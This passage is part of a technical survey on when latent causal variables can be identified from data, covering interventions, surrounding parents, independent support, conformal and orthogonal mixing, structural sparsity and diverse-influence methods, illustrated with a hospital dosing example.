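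Because the targets are unknown, a false model might still confuse the intervention on severity with the one on dose. Von Kügelgen and colleagues exclude this with a genericity condition. For each patient, take the ratio

$$r = \frac{\tilde p_2(z_2)}{p_2(z_2 \mid z_1)},$$

the density of the dose under randomisation divided by its density under the usual rule. The condition is that $r$ must have different distributions before and after the intervention on severity. This normally holds, but symmetry can violate it. Let the noise and the randomised dose both be standard Gaussian, and let the intervention move severity from a Gaussian with mean 1 to one with mean $-1$, both with unit variance. Flipping the signs of severity and noise turns one environment into the other and leaves $r$ unchanged, so the two distributions of $r$ are the same.

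For any number of variables, their theorem requires two hard interventions on each. Imagine two hospitals that both assign doses at random, one of them giving higher doses on average, and that otherwise have the same patients. When we subtract one log-density from the other, everything cancels except the two dose distributions:

$$\log \tilde p_2(z_2) - \log \tilde{\tilde p}_2(z_2) = \text{a function of a single estimate}.$$

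If the left side is strictly monotonic in $z_2$, then $z_2$ depends on that one estimate. This step replaces the percentile argument, and the theorem does not require an environment without interventions. Researchers must know which two environments form a pair, but they don't need to know which variable the pair targets. Repeating one experiment with different settings could produce such a pair.

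Von Kügelgen and colleagues also simulated 50 two-variable systems, each with one environment free of interventions and one hard intervention per variable. For each system, they fitted a separate model for every combination of causal graph and intervention targets. The model with the correct combination usually fit held-out data best, and only its estimates correlated almost perfectly with the true variables. One of the theorem's conditions is that the ratio of the new to the old density of the effect has a non-zero slope at every point. The simulated mechanisms violated this condition because they were linear and Gaussian, which makes the slope zero along a line. The results suggest that such a small violation does little harm.

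### Links that vanish at a reference point

Two other papers assume that strengths vary and that each link vanishes under some condition. *Identifying Weight-Variant Latent Causal Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies linear models with Gaussian noise in which every strength is a function of $u$. It requires that the noise and the strengths vary enough and that every strength is zero at $u = 0$. Conversely, it proves that if a strength never changes, or contains a constant part as in $\lambda(u) + b$, the affected variable is unidentifiable. This is because, as in the hospital example, choosing $c = -b$ moves the constant part into the mixing function.

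Any function $a(u)$ can be written as $a(u) - a(0)$ plus the constant $a(0)$, so the condition only makes sense relative to a reference point. Here that point is $u = 0$, and requiring the link to vanish there fixes $c$.

Liu and colleagues say that the data need not include observations at $u = 0$, because the requirement restricts the class of functions and not the sample. Whether the requirement then rules out a shift depends on how narrow the class is. For example, shifting strengths of 1 at $u = 1$ and 2 at $u = 2$ by $c = 3$ gives 4 and 5. If strengths must be proportional to $u$, no nonzero shift is possible. If they can be any polynomial that vanishes at zero, this shift is possible, because some such polynomial takes the values 4 and 5. Liu and colleagues' theorem allows functions given by a Taylor series, which include all polynomials. Observing a continuous range of $u$ determines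 such a function at zero, but observing a finite number of environments elsewhere does not.

A later paper, *Towards Identifiable Latent Additive Noise Models* by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), drops linearity and writes each latent variable as

$$z_i = g_i^u(\text{direct causes of } z_i) + n_i,$$

where $n_i$ is independent noise. For every variable there must be some environment $u_i$ in which $g_i^u$ doesn't respond to the causes at all. This environment can differ from one variable to the next. If a variable has such an environment, it is identifiable up to shift and scale, even if its direct causes aren't. Otherwise, the paper proves, it isn't identifiable.

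Liu and colleagues add that researchers needn't know which variables an intervention affects. They argue that $z_2$ reduces to its noise $n_2$ in environment $u_2$, so we can look for the estimate that reduces to the same noise. The hospital example shows a gap in this argument. If five hospitals have strengths 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the noise varies as the theorem requires, then setting $c = -1$ changes the strengths to $-1$, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each model has a hospital where the dose reduces to noise, though not the same one. Both models therefore meet the stated conditions, yet $\hat z_2$ mixes dose and severity. The theorem holds if $u_2$ is the same environment for every candidate model. Researchers then need to know the environment, but not which variable the intervention affects.

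In some applications, researchers would know which environments remove a given dependence. Liu and colleagues suggest cell images as an example, where the latent variables are protein levels and each environment uses a different chemical compound. Some compounds are known to block a particular interaction between proteins, and a biologist who has chosen one of these also knows which images come from the cells that received it.

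### Surrounding parents

Soft interventions don't leave every variable mixed. Extend the hospital example with the concentration of the drug in the blood,

$$z_3 = b_u z_2 + \varepsilon_3,$$

which depends on the dose but not directly on severity. If we again replace the dose by $\hat z_2 = z_2 + c z_1$, the concentration becomes $b_u \hat z_2 - c\, b_u z_1 + \varepsilon_3$. The false model thus needs a direct link from severity to concentration. Adding a multiple of severity to $z_3$ can cancel this link only if $b_u$ is the same in every hospital. If $b_u$ varies, the extra link remains, and the sparsity constraint of Zhang and colleagues rules the model out. The dose is therefore recoverable without any randomisation.

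Now suppose that severity also affects concentration directly, with some strength $a'_u$, because sicker patients clear the drug more slowly. Replacing the dose then changes this strength to $a'_u - c\, b_u$ but adds no new link, so nothing distinguishes the false model from the true one.

The concept of surrounding parents, used in Ng and colleagues' theorem, captures the difference. Severity *surrounds* dose only in the second version of the example, where it directly causes both the dose and the dose's only effect. Jin and Syrgkanis also use this concept, which comes from earlier work by Varıcı and colleagues.

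If a variable has no effects, all its direct causes surround it, because it has no effects that they would also need to cause. Every causal graph with at least one link contains a variable with direct causes but no effects, since following the arrows eventually leads to one. So if soft interventions cannot separate a variable from the direct causes that surround it, they can never recover all the variables unless the variables are causally unrelated.

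Jin and Syrgkanis prove that environments that only change dependence cannot always separate a latent variable from its parents. In their main setting, both the causal relations and the mixing are linear. At most one noise variable may be Gaussian, no two may have the same distribution, and the strengths of the links into each variable must vary enough across environments. All the causal mechanisms can change at once, and the changes need not be known. With $n$ latent variables, $n$ environments are then enough to recover the causal graph exactly, and each latent variable up to a mixture with its surrounding parents.

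The matching impossibility theorem applies to every model and every set of environments that meet the conditions. In each case, another model also meets the conditions, fits equally well, and mixes each variable with all its surrounding parents. The same holds for nonlinear causal relations and general mixing functions when each intervention is soft and targets a single variable.

### Counting soft interventions

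Even the mixtures with surrounding parents can require many soft interventions if each one affects a single variable. In the second version of the example, concentration has two direct causes, so each hospital has a pair of strengths $(a'_u, b_u)$. Suppose a single soft intervention on concentration gives us two such pairs, $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 3)$. Define $\hat z_2 = z_2 + \tfrac12 z_1$ and $\hat z_3 = z_3 - \tfrac12 z_1$. The link from severity to concentration then has strength

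$$a'_u - \tfrac12 b_u - \tfrac12,$$

which is zero for both pairs. The false model has lost a true link, so even the causal graph is wrong. Two points in the plane always lie on a line, and this is what allows the link to disappear. A third pair that lies off the line prevents it, which takes a second soft intervention.

In general, a variable with $p$ direct causes needs at least $p$ soft interventions of its own. Jin and Syrgkanis show that the total number of interventions can grow with the square of the number of variables, using a graph in which every earlier variable causes every later one. With ten variables, this graph needs 45. Ten environments are enough if each one changes all the causal relations at once, because every variable then gets a new set of strengths each time. Uncontrolled variation can therefore be more useful than careful interventions on one variable at a time.

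Jin and Syrgkanis tested an algorithm based on the linear theorem on 160 random models with 5, 8 or 10 latent variables. With enough data, it recovered the exact causal graph in about 80% of them. The median error was below 1% when mixing with surrounding parents wasn't counted as an error. When it was counted, the error stayed small for variables without surrounding parents but was typically much larger for the others, and often close to its maximum. They suggest that numerical problems may explain some of these extreme cases, since the algorithm has to pick one vector from a space in which all mixtures fit equally well. The results were also sensitive to the threshold below which the algorithm treats a number as zero.

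### When is a hard intervention necessary?

Knowing the causal graph doesn't remove the need for hard interventions. *Causal Component Analysis* (Liang, Kekić et al., 2023) assumes that researchers know both the graph and the target of every intervention. It calls hard interventions "perfect" and uses "soft" for any intervention that doesn't fix a variable at one value, such as a randomised dose.

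For a chain $z_1 \to z_2 \to z_3$, one intervention per variable gives these guarantees:

| Interventions | Estimate of $z_1$ | Estimate of $z_2$ | Estimate of $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per variable, soft | $z_1$ | $z_1, z_2$ | $z_1, z_2, z_3$ |
| One per variable, hard | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ |

With soft interventions, the estimate of each variable can contain all of that variable's direct and indirect causes. Adding more soft interventions can rule out some of these causes. With six suitably varied ones on $z_3$, its estimate can no longer contain $z_1$, but it can still contain $z_2$. Soft interventions cannot remove $z_2$ because it surrounds $z_3$, meaning that it directly causes $z_3$ and every variable that $z_3$ directly causes.

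Liang and colleagues also prove that hard interventions on all variables but one are not enough if the remaining variable has a direct cause. In the hospital example, new patients alone are therefore not enough. If every hospital uses the same dosing rule, we can add any multiple of severity to the dose, even though we know that severity causes dose and not the reverse. For independent latent variables, $n-1$ interventions are both sufficient and necessary.

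A hard intervention must also change the variable's distribution enough that the slope of its log-density differs before and after the intervention at almost every point. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with two independent variables whose densities are flat over the same square in all three environments (no intervention, an intervention on the first variable, and an intervention on the second). We can draw a circle inside the square and rotate its contents, by a large angle near the centre and less and less towards the edge. This rotation preserves areas, so it leaves the constant densities unchanged. It mixes the two variables inside the circle, and we could not detect it from data in these environments.

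In time series, less of the dependence has to be removed. *Causal Representation Learning for Instantaneous and Temporal Effects in Interactive Systems* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) studies effects within a time step, such as a light switch turning on a bulb before the next video frame. Its method, iCITRIS, uses partially-perfect interventions, which remove the influence of a variable's causes within the same time step but can leave the influence of the past. For example, an intervention can set a variable to its previous value plus noise.

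Lippe and colleagues prove that a variable cannot be separated from the others if it can have causes within the time step and no partially-perfect intervention targets it. Their example has the same form as the hospital example, with $C_1 + C_2$ in place of $C_2$. Their method, iCITRIS, recovers the causal graph and the part of each variable that the interventions affect. If the interventions move an object sideways but never up or down, iCITRIS doesn't recover its height. This result requires that every variable has a partially-perfect intervention, researchers record which variables each intervention targets, no target is a fixed function of another, and iCITRIS picks the graph with the fewest links. Observing the targets directly avoids the problem of the strengths 0, 1 and 2.

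These necessity results are compatible with the recovery of dose, or of moisture on the lawn, from soft changes alone, because the two sets of results allow different fitted models. Lippe and colleagues prove their lemma without restricting the graph within a time step, and the 2026 paper on additive noise also allows any graph. A model with $z_2 + c z_1$ in place of $z_2$ is then admissible even if it needs a new link from severity to concentration. The results that recover $z_2$ exclude such models, either by a sparsity constraint, as Li, Shen and colleagues do for time series, or by requiring the strengths in the fitted model to vary independently. Neither restriction helps recover a variable with surrounding parents, because replacing it adds no link.

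### Independent ranges

If we restrict the mixing function, the intervention doesn't have to remove all the dependence. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan et al., 2022) requires only that the latent variables have independent support, which for two variables means that every possible value of one can occur together with every possible value of the other. The variables may still be dependent, since some combinations can be much more common than others.

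Suppose severity $z_1$ runs from $-1$ to $1$ and the dose $z_2$ can be anything from $-1$ to $1$ at any severity, although sicker patients usually get more. Then $\hat z_2 = z_2 + c z_1$ runs from $c-1$ to $c+1$ for the sickest patients and from $-c-1$ to $-c+1$ for the least ill. The two ranges are the same only if $c = 0$.

A soft intervention can meet this condition. Ahuja and colleagues describe two balls in a box, where the position of the first limits where the second can be. An intervention that only weakens this influence may let the second ball appear anywhere in the box.

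This works only if the mixing function is a polynomial and the latent variables are bounded. The polynomial assumption reduces the possible re-mixing maps to linear ones plus a shift. With one latent variable and quadratic mixing, for example, the model reproduces the data only if both $\hat z$ and $\hat z^2$ are at most quadratic in $z$. If $\hat z$ were quadratic, $\hat z^2$ would have degree four, so $\hat z$ must be linear in $z$. The condition on ranges then removes the remaining linear mixing. Without the polynomial assumption, a smooth map could mix the variables inside the square of possible values and leave its border in place, like the twist described by Liang and colleagues. Without bounds, the condition does not rule out linear mixing. For example, two Gaussian variables can take any pair of values, and so can $z_1$ and $z_2 + c z_1$ for every $c$.

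If every pair of latent variables has independent support, a single environment is enough to recover each variable up to order, shift and scale. If the supports become independent only under an intervention, and only between the target and some of the other variables, the estimates separate into groups. In both cases, researchers must know where the supports are independent. With bounded noise and strengths of 0, 1 and 2, subtracting severity from the dose again makes the second hospital look like the one with independent ranges.

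In simulations with polynomial mixing and no interventions, the average correlation between estimated and true variables was about 0.99 for six uniformly distributed latent variables and 0.91 to 0.95 for ten. It fell to between 0.59 and 0.73 when causal links between the variables violated the condition on ranges. This comparison doesn't show that independent ranges are enough, because the uniform variables were fully independent. In a more relevant test, where the uniform variables were correlated with each other, Ahuja and colleagues also report high correlations between estimated and true variables.

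They also tried images of the two balls, where the mixing isn't polynomial, and used interventions that fix one coordinate at a constant value. With one such intervention per coordinate, the average correlation was only 0.33 to 0.43, depending on how the balls' positions were related. With five per coordinate, each at a different value, it rose to between 0.77 and 0.88.

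## Is sufficient variability necessary, or can another assumption replace it?

The claim that latent variables cannot be identified without variability can mean that independence alone does not identify them, or that their distribution must change if the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function. It can also mean that the rank condition must hold, which requires the $2n$ difference vectors in the Assumption of Variability to be linearly independent.

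Darmois's construction proves the claim about independence. The claim about the rank condition is false, and the one about changing distributions needs qualifying. A single distribution can be enough for identifiability if we restrict the mixing function.

### Identifiable models that break the rank condition

As we saw, independent Gaussian latent variables with mean zero break the rank condition when only their variances change. But Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, in their work on variational autoencoders, proved a theorem that covers this family. It concerns exponential families of order one, where each latent variable has a single sufficient statistic $T_i$. The theorem gives component-wise identifiability if $n+1$ values of $u$ give linearly independent parameter changes, the mixing function has continuous partial derivatives, and no $T_i$ is monotonic. In the Gaussian family, $T_i(z_i)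 = z_i^2$ is not monotonic, so 11 suitable environments are enough for ten latent variables.

The argument depends on the point where $T_i$ turns. For any order-one family with $n+1$ suitable environments, $T(z) = A\,\hat T(\hat z) + d$. Differentiate the first row with respect to $\hat z_j$:

$$T_1'(z_1)\, \frac{\partial z_1}{\partial \hat z_j} = a_{1j}\, \hat T_j'(\hat z_j).$$

Suppose $T_1$ has a turning point at $z_1 = c$. Then the left side is zero for every $j$ on the surface $z_1 = c$, which has $n-1$ dimensions. If $a_{11}$ and $a_{12}$ were both non-zero, $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$ would both have to be at turning points of their own statistics everywhere on this surface. But if those turning points are isolated, fixing two estimates leaves only $n-2$ dimensions, and a smooth invertible map cannot send the surface into a set of lower dimension. The same argument applies to any two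 coefficients $a_{1j}$, so $z_1$ depends on a single estimate.

If $T_i$ is monotonic, there is no such surface, but recovery can still fail, as it does for Gaussians when only their means change. Recovery can succeed when the latent variables are waiting times with exponential distributions and only their rates change. In that case $T_i(z_i) = z_i$, so the true waiting times are a linear mixture of the transformed estimates $\hat T_j(\hat z_j)$. The true waiting times are also independent and non-Gaussian within each environment, so the result on linear mixing implies that each one depends on only one estimate. More generally, with monotonic statistics and $n+1$ suitable environments, recovery can fail only if at least two of the variables $T_i(z_i)$ are Gaussian.

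We can't lower the number of environments much further in the variance-only family. Suppose two variables have inverse variances $(1,1)$ in one environment and $(2,3)$ in another. The ratio of the two densities depends only on $z_1^2 + 2z_2^2$, so it is constant along nested ellipses. Points can move along these ellipses at speeds that preserve the first density. This motion also preserves the second density, because the ratio doesn't change along an ellipse. The motion mixes the two variables, but a fitted model can compensate for it in the mixing function and still match the data from both environments. A third environment with inverse variances $(3,2)$ reveals this mixing, because the ratio of its density to the first is constant along different ellipses.

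### What has to change when the mixing function is unrestricted

If the mixing function can be anything and the data are independent draws from one distribution, assuming that the latent variables are independent isn't enough to distinguish the true solution from the many false ones. Something has to vary in that case, but it doesn't have to be the distribution of the observations.

Suppose each data point is a pair of photographs of the same object, taken under two independently chosen lights, and every photograph comes from the same distribution. We train two encoders, one for each photograph, to give equal outputs on every pair. The first output is a function of the object and the first light, and the second is a function of the object and the second light. Since any two lights can occur together, the outputs can agree on every pair only if neither depends on the light. If the encoders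 also keep all the information about the object, they recover it up to an invertible function. We can still describe this as variation across values of $u$ by letting $u$ be the second photograph, because the distribution of the object given $u$ then changes from pair to pair.

In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) treat such pairs and many other cases as instances of one procedure, which looks for the part of a representation that shares a known property, such as its value or distribution, across data sets. By their count, this explains 30 published results. The procedure does not cover proofs based on linearly independent changes, such as the one for the Assumption of Variability.

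Their definition of a shared property still assumes a form of variability, because it requires that no function involving any other latent variable has the property too. Taken literally, this is very demanding. If $z_2$ is Gaussian with unit variance and its mean moves from 0 to 1 between environments, then $(z_2 - \tfrac12)^2$ has the same distribution in both, so a simple shift in the mean violates the requirement.

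The procedure recovers the variables that *don't* change. Yao and colleagues show with a two-variable example that it does not recover the others. Let $z_1$ have the same distribution in every environment while that of $z_2$ changes, and let the mixing function be the identity, $x = z$. The estimates

$$\hat z_1 = z_1, \qquad \hat z_2 = z_2 - z_1$$

reproduce the data through $x = (\hat z_1, \hat z_1 + \hat z_2)$, and $\hat z_1$ still has the same distribution everywhere. So the change in $z_2$ helps to isolate $z_1$ but leaves $z_2$ mixed. Readers may recognise the shift from the hospital example, with $c = -1$.

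They also prove that the changing variables are recoverable as a block if they are independent of the unchanged ones and the encoder loses no information. However, the proof assumes without proof that the estimated block carries no information about the unchanged variables. Without that assumption, the example above is still a counterexample, because $z_2 - z_1$ remains a possible estimate when $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent. We therefore also have to require independence in the fitted model. If only one variable changes, the percentile argument from the randomised doses then completes the proof.

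Two changing variables may not be identifiable even if both of their distributions change. Suppose $z_2$ and $z_3$ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and a shared variance that changes, and their estimates are the pair rotated through an angle that depends on $z_1$. For any given variance, the rotated pair has the same distribution at every value of $z_1$, so it is independent of $z_1$, even though each estimate is a function of $z_1$ as well as of $z_2$ and $z_3$. To rule this out, the distributions of $z_2$ and $z_3$ must change in different ways.

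The change need not come from a real intervention. Yao and colleagues simulated a chain $z_1 \to z_2 \to z_3$ and gave $z_2$ a new distribution, but let $z_3$ still depend on the old value of $z_2$, which makes no causal sense. The marginal distributions of $z_1$ and $z_3$ therefore did not change. The estimated block explained about 86% of the variance of $z_1$, 87% of $z_3$ and 7% of $z_2$.

A necessary and sufficient condition exists for the simpler problem of deciding which of two observed variables, such as severity and dose, causes the other. In *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2025) prove that, under faithfulness, the direction can be determined if and only if the environments differ in at least one of two ways. With cause variability, the distribution of the cause changes but its effect on the other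 variable stays the same, as when hospitals share a dosing rule but have different patients. With mechanism variability, the distribution of the cause stays the same but its effect changes, as when hospitals have similar patients but different dosing rules.

The reason is an asymmetry between the two factorisations of the joint distribution. If the hospitals differ only in their patients, $p(\text{dose} \mid \text{severity})$ is the same in all of them. In the other factorisation, both $p(\text{dose})$ and $p(\text{severity} \mid \text{dose})$ normally change, and they change together. Variation across hospitals is necessary only if we assume nothing about the functions. For example, if the relation is linear and the noise non-Gaussian, we can identify the direction from a single distribution.

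The theorem doesn't address the recovery of latent variables, but Reizinger and colleagues apply the distinction there by treating the latent variables as the cause and the observations as the effect. Time-contrastive learning then uses cause variability, since the mixing function is fixed. If $z_i = \sigma_i(u)\,\varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is a standard Gaussian, we can also describe the same data with a fixed distribution for the $\varepsilon_i$ and a mixing function that changes with $u$, because it first multiplies each $\varepsilon_i$ by $\sigma_i(u)$. The latent variables are just as identifiable under this description. Reizinger and colleagues illustrate it with one patient's condition measured by several diagnostic methods, but that example goes beyond their result. The result allows the mixing function to change only by transforming each latent variable separately, so it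 doesn't cover moving the microphones at the cocktail party.

### Mixing functions that preserve angles

Restricting the mixing function can replace the assumption that distributions change, if the restriction leaves the function little freedom to behave differently at different points. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) studies conformal maps, which preserve angles. Near any point, such a map acts like a rotation (perhaps with a reflection) combined with a uniform scaling, so its Jacobian is a scalar times an orthogonal matrix. The Mercator projection of the globe is an example.

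If the true and the fitted mixing function are both conformal, so is the re-mixing map $v$. In three or more dimensions, a theorem by Liouville implies that $v$ is built from shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scalings and the inversion $z \mapsto z/|z|^2$. This leaves only finitely many parameters, which makes the problem close to linear ICA. Buchholz and colleagues prove that independent latent variables, at most one of them Gaussian, are then recoverable up to order, sign, shift and a common scale. There are far more conformal maps in two dimensions, so their result for that case also requires each latent variable to fill a bounded interval, with a density that stays between two positive bounds.

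Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, object that the maps allowed by Liouville's theorem are too restrictive for most real processes. This is fair when there are as many observed variables as latent ones. When there are more, the observations can lie on a curved surface, and the class of angle-preserving maps is much richer. For example, rolling up a sheet of paper preserves every angle drawn on it. The theorem of Buchholz and colleagues covers such cases because $v$ still maps the latent space to itself.

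Other restrictions on the mixing function, such as volume preservation, are too weak to replace sufficient variability. A volume-preserving function has a Jacobian determinant of 1 everywhere. With three latent variables, the Jacobian has nine entries, and volume preservation imposes only one constraint on them, while the conformal condition imposes five. A volume-preserving function can stir the latent space like an incompressible fluid. Buchholz and colleagues prove that some of these functions leave the latent distribution unchanged, so the variables remain unidentifiable even if we know that distribution.

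Orthogonal mixing functions lie in between. The columns of their Jacobian are perpendicular, so small changes in two latent variables move the observation in perpendicular directions, but possibly by different amounts. Gresele and colleagues proposed this class, and Buchholz and colleagues later proved a local result for it. We cannot continuously deform an orthogonal mixing function into a false solution if the deformation does not change the function near the edges of the latent range.

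This doesn't exclude false solutions that can't be reached by deforming the true one. In a round Gaussian cloud in the plane, the horizontal and vertical coordinates are independent, but so are the radius and angle. Both coordinate systems have perpendicular grid lines, so we can't tell from the data which one is correct.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) adds conditions that exclude such cases. One is that the mixing function, written in terms of each latent variable's percentile, must extend smoothly to the edges of the range without collapsing any direction there. Radius and angle violate this because all angles share the point at the centre. Gaussian coordinates violate it because their values go to infinity as the percentile approaches 0 or 100. Another condition is that, for any two mixing functions in the class that differ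 by a re-mixing map, the perpendicular directions of one may rotate relative to those of the other only in a way that already shows when the variables change one at a time. Under these conditions, Simon and colleagues prove that orthogonality identifies independent latent variables, provided that at most one is Gaussian.

The latent variables may also depend on each other if they are bounded and every combination of their values can occur. Without this condition, the identity map is a counterexample. Its Jacobian has perpendicular columns, so a model with $\hat z = x$ fits any data and attributes all the structure to dependence between the latents. Ahuja and colleagues combined the same condition on ranges with polynomial mixing, which excludes maps that twist the inside of the square of possible values. Orthogonality also excludes these twists, because turning inner circles further than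 outer ones stops the grid lines from meeting at right angles. The condition at the edges is still necessary, because some conformal maps of a square onto itself slide a corner to the middle of an edge. These maps mix the two variables while keeping the grid perpendicular, and the edge condition excludes them because they flatten a right angle into a straight line.

For the conformal case, the short proof by Simon and colleagues has a gap. It converts each variable to percentiles, so that independence makes $v$ preserve volume, and then uses the fact that a map preserving both angles and volume is rigid. But the conversion stretches each axis separately, so $v$ no longer preserves angles in the new coordinates. The longer proof by Buchholz and colleagues doesn't have this gap.

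Simon and colleagues trained 720 neural networks on simulated data with three, six or nine latent variables. Without a penalty for non-perpendicular columns, the networks fitted the data well but did not recover the variables. With the penalty, recovery was often close to perfect, and about as good for dependent variables as for independent ones. The simulations all used orthogonal mixing, so they don't show how often it occurs in real data. Simon and colleagues also experimented with variational autoencoders, which usually give each data point a distribution with independent latent coordinates. This pushes the network towards an orthogonal Jacobian. When they allowed more general distributions, a standard measure of how well the factors are separated fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on one image collection and from 0.53 to 0.18 on another.

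### Sparse influences

Another kind of restriction leaves the functions free but limits which observations each latent variable affects. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* calls it structural sparsity. For every latent variable, there must be a group of observed variables that all depend on it and have no other latent variable in common. Suppose microphone 1 picks up speakers 1 and 2, microphone 2 picks up speakers 2 and 3, and microphone 3 picks up speakers 1 and 3. Then microphones 1 and 3 have only speaker 1 in common, microphones 1 and 2 only speaker 2, and microphones 2 and 3 only speaker 3. The theorem assumes that the latent variables are independent and that the estimated mixing function has the fewest non-zero entries in its Jacobian among the models that fit.

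The argument resembles the one for sparse Markov networks. Since $v$ is invertible, we can number the estimates so that at a given point each $z_k$ depends on $\hat z_k$. If influences through different speakers do not cancel, a microphone that depends on $z_k$ also depends on $\hat z_k$. The fitted model then contains every true link, and the sparsest one contains no others. Now suppose $z_1$ also depended on $\hat z_2$. Microphones 1 and 3 would both depend on $\hat z_2$, and since the links match, both would pick up speaker 2. Microphone 3 does not pick up speaker 2, so $z_1$ cannot depend on $\hat z_2$.

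Everything depends on ruling out cancellation. Consider two linear mixing matrices:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A' = \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt{3/2} & \sqrt{1/2} & 0 \\ 0 & \sqrt2 & \sqrt3 \\ \sqrt{2/3} & 0 & \sqrt{4/3} \end{pmatrix}.$$

In both matrices, the rows have squared lengths 2, 5 and 2, and the dot products between pairs of rows are 1, 1 and 2. If the latent variables are independent standard Gaussians, both matrices therefore give the observations the same distribution. Both also have six links in the same places, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer either one. But the columns of $A'$ are not multiples of those of $A$, so each model's latent variables are mixtures of the other's.

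The nonlinear theorem excludes this case by requiring the Jacobian to vary. For each observed variable, the gradients at different points must together span every direction that its links allow. A linear map fails because its Jacobian is the same everywhere. This requirement is itself a kind of sufficient variability. It requires linearly independent vectors at different points of the latent space, whereas the Assumption of Variability requires them across different environments.

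The argument does not use independence, but we can't simply drop it. Suppose we keep speakers 1 and 3 as latent variables and replace speaker 2 with the signal of microphone 1. Microphone 1 then has one link, microphone 2 has three and microphone 3 has two, for a total of six again. This model fits exactly, whatever the nonlinear mixing is. Independence rules it out because microphone 1's signal depends on speaker 1. Another part of the theorem's assumption also rules it out, by forbidding this kind of cancellation in the fitted model.

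Zheng and Zhang point out that structural sparsity is easier to satisfy when there are many observed variables, and they extend the theorem to cases with more observed than latent variables. With a million pixels, for example, it is enough to find a few suitable pixels for each latent variable. They also allow some dependence between latent variables, but only by bringing back an auxiliary variable $u$. The latent variables that change with $u$ may depend on each other in any way, while the unchanged ones must be independent and satisfy structural sparsity. If $n_D$ variables change, $n_D + 1$ suitable values of $u$ separate the two groups, under a further condition on how the distribution changes. Sparsity then recovers each unchanged variable individually, but the changing ones can be recovered only as a group. If two of ten latent variables change, this takes three values of $u$ instead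 of 21.

The links between $u$ and the latent variables can also be sparse. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) assume that each observed class involves only some latent concepts. For example, "shark" involves *predator*, *sleek body* and *ocean*, while "turtle" involves *ocean* and *shell*. The mixing function can be any smooth invertible function, but the concepts must be independent given the class, and the fitted model must have as few links as possible between classes and concepts. Then, for any two classes, the estimates of concepts that belong to only one of them are not mixed with the other's concepts. In the example, the estimates of *predator* and *sleek body* may be mixed with each other but not with *ocean* or *shell*. If the classes are diverse enough, they prove component-wise identifiability for all concepts that depend on the class.

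This approach therefore replaces the requirement of $2n+1$ values with a requirement on the pattern of links, but it still needs several classes. The theorem also takes derivatives with respect to the class variables, so it suits graded attributes better than yes-or-no labels.

We don't know how often real mixing functions are sparse. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* includes a test on computer-drawn triangles, in which four estimates visibly controlled rotation, width, height and shade. This suggests that the conditions can hold at least roughly, but nobody knows the true pattern of links in these images. The paper also describes cases where the conditions fail, such as when recordists in a safari park crowd their microphones into one spot and every microphone picks up almost every animal.

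### Diverse influences

Nguyen and Fu (2025), in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, allow every observed variable to depend on every latent variable, and the latent variables to depend on each other in any way. They require instead that the observed variables respond in sufficiently different ways. Their method maximises

$$\log \det\bigl( J_{\hat g}^{\top} J_{\hat g} \bigr),$$

averaged over the data, among models that fit exactly and whose Jacobian has bounded rows. The bound is on the sum of the absolute values in each row, so that no observed variable responds too strongly to the latent variables as a whole.

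A special case shows why this works. Suppose that at every point the absolute values in each row of $J_g$ sum to at most 1, and that for each latent variable some observed variable responds to it alone, with derivative 1. Since $J_{\hat g} = J_g J_v$, the rows of $J_v$ are then among the rows of $J_{\hat g}$, so their absolute values must also sum to at most 1. Maximising the volume means maximising $|\det J_v|$, because the contribution of $J_g$ is the same for every model that fits. $|\det J_v|$ is at most the product of the lengths of the rows of $J_v$, and a row's length is at most the sum of its absolute values. So $|\det J_v|$ is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only if each row has a single non-zero entry.

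The general theorem can hold even if every observed variable responds to more than one latent variable. Each row of $J_g$ is a point in $n$-dimensional space. The bound confines these points to a diamond, and their convex hull must contain the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the diamond. In practice, each latent variable must dominate at least two observed variables, raising one and lowering the other. This requires at least $2n$ observed variables, and having many more helps.

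In simulations with five latent variables and 60 observed ones, the method's estimates explained 87% to 92% of the variance of the true variables, compared with 42% to 67% for three alternatives. Nguyen and Fu built these data to satisfy the condition at least approximately. The advantage disappeared as the number of observed variables shrank. With three latent and five observed variables, a sparsity-based method explained 78% of the variance and theirs explained 64%. They also simulated the activity of 178 genes under five regulators, using a network of known regulatory links from mice. Each of their method's estimates matched one regulator almost perfectly, while the sparsity-based method separated the regulators only partly.

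### Is it better to do without an auxiliary variable?

The main complaint about auxiliary variables, raised by both *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* and Zheng and Zhang, is that the theorems require too many values of them. The most general theorem requires $2n+1$, which means 21 class labels for ten latent variables. Other results require fewer: $n+1$ for Gaussian latents whose variances alone change, and $n_D+1$ in Zheng and Zhang's own result. A long recording usually provides enough values, since each time segment or previous observation supplies another.

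Zheng and Zhang also object that every latent variable has to depend on $u$. The 2019 theorem does require this, but time-contrastive learning and the later work on domain adaptation by Kong and colleagues do not.

Simon and colleagues object that auxiliary variables are an undesirable form of supervision and aren't always available, and Nguyen and Fu add that conditional independence may not hold either. When $u$ is time, nobody has to label anything, so "supervision" is the wrong word. The objection does hold for unlabelled photographs, and Buchholz and colleagues think learning from a single distribution has most of its practical promise with such data.

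However, restrictions on the mixing function can be harder to test. Among the models that fit any data set, there is a sparsest one and one with the largest Jacobian volume, whether or not the true mixing function is sparse or its influences are diverse. A good fit is therefore not evidence for either assumption. A conformal model is easier to refute, because most distributions cannot arise from conformal mixing of independent variables.

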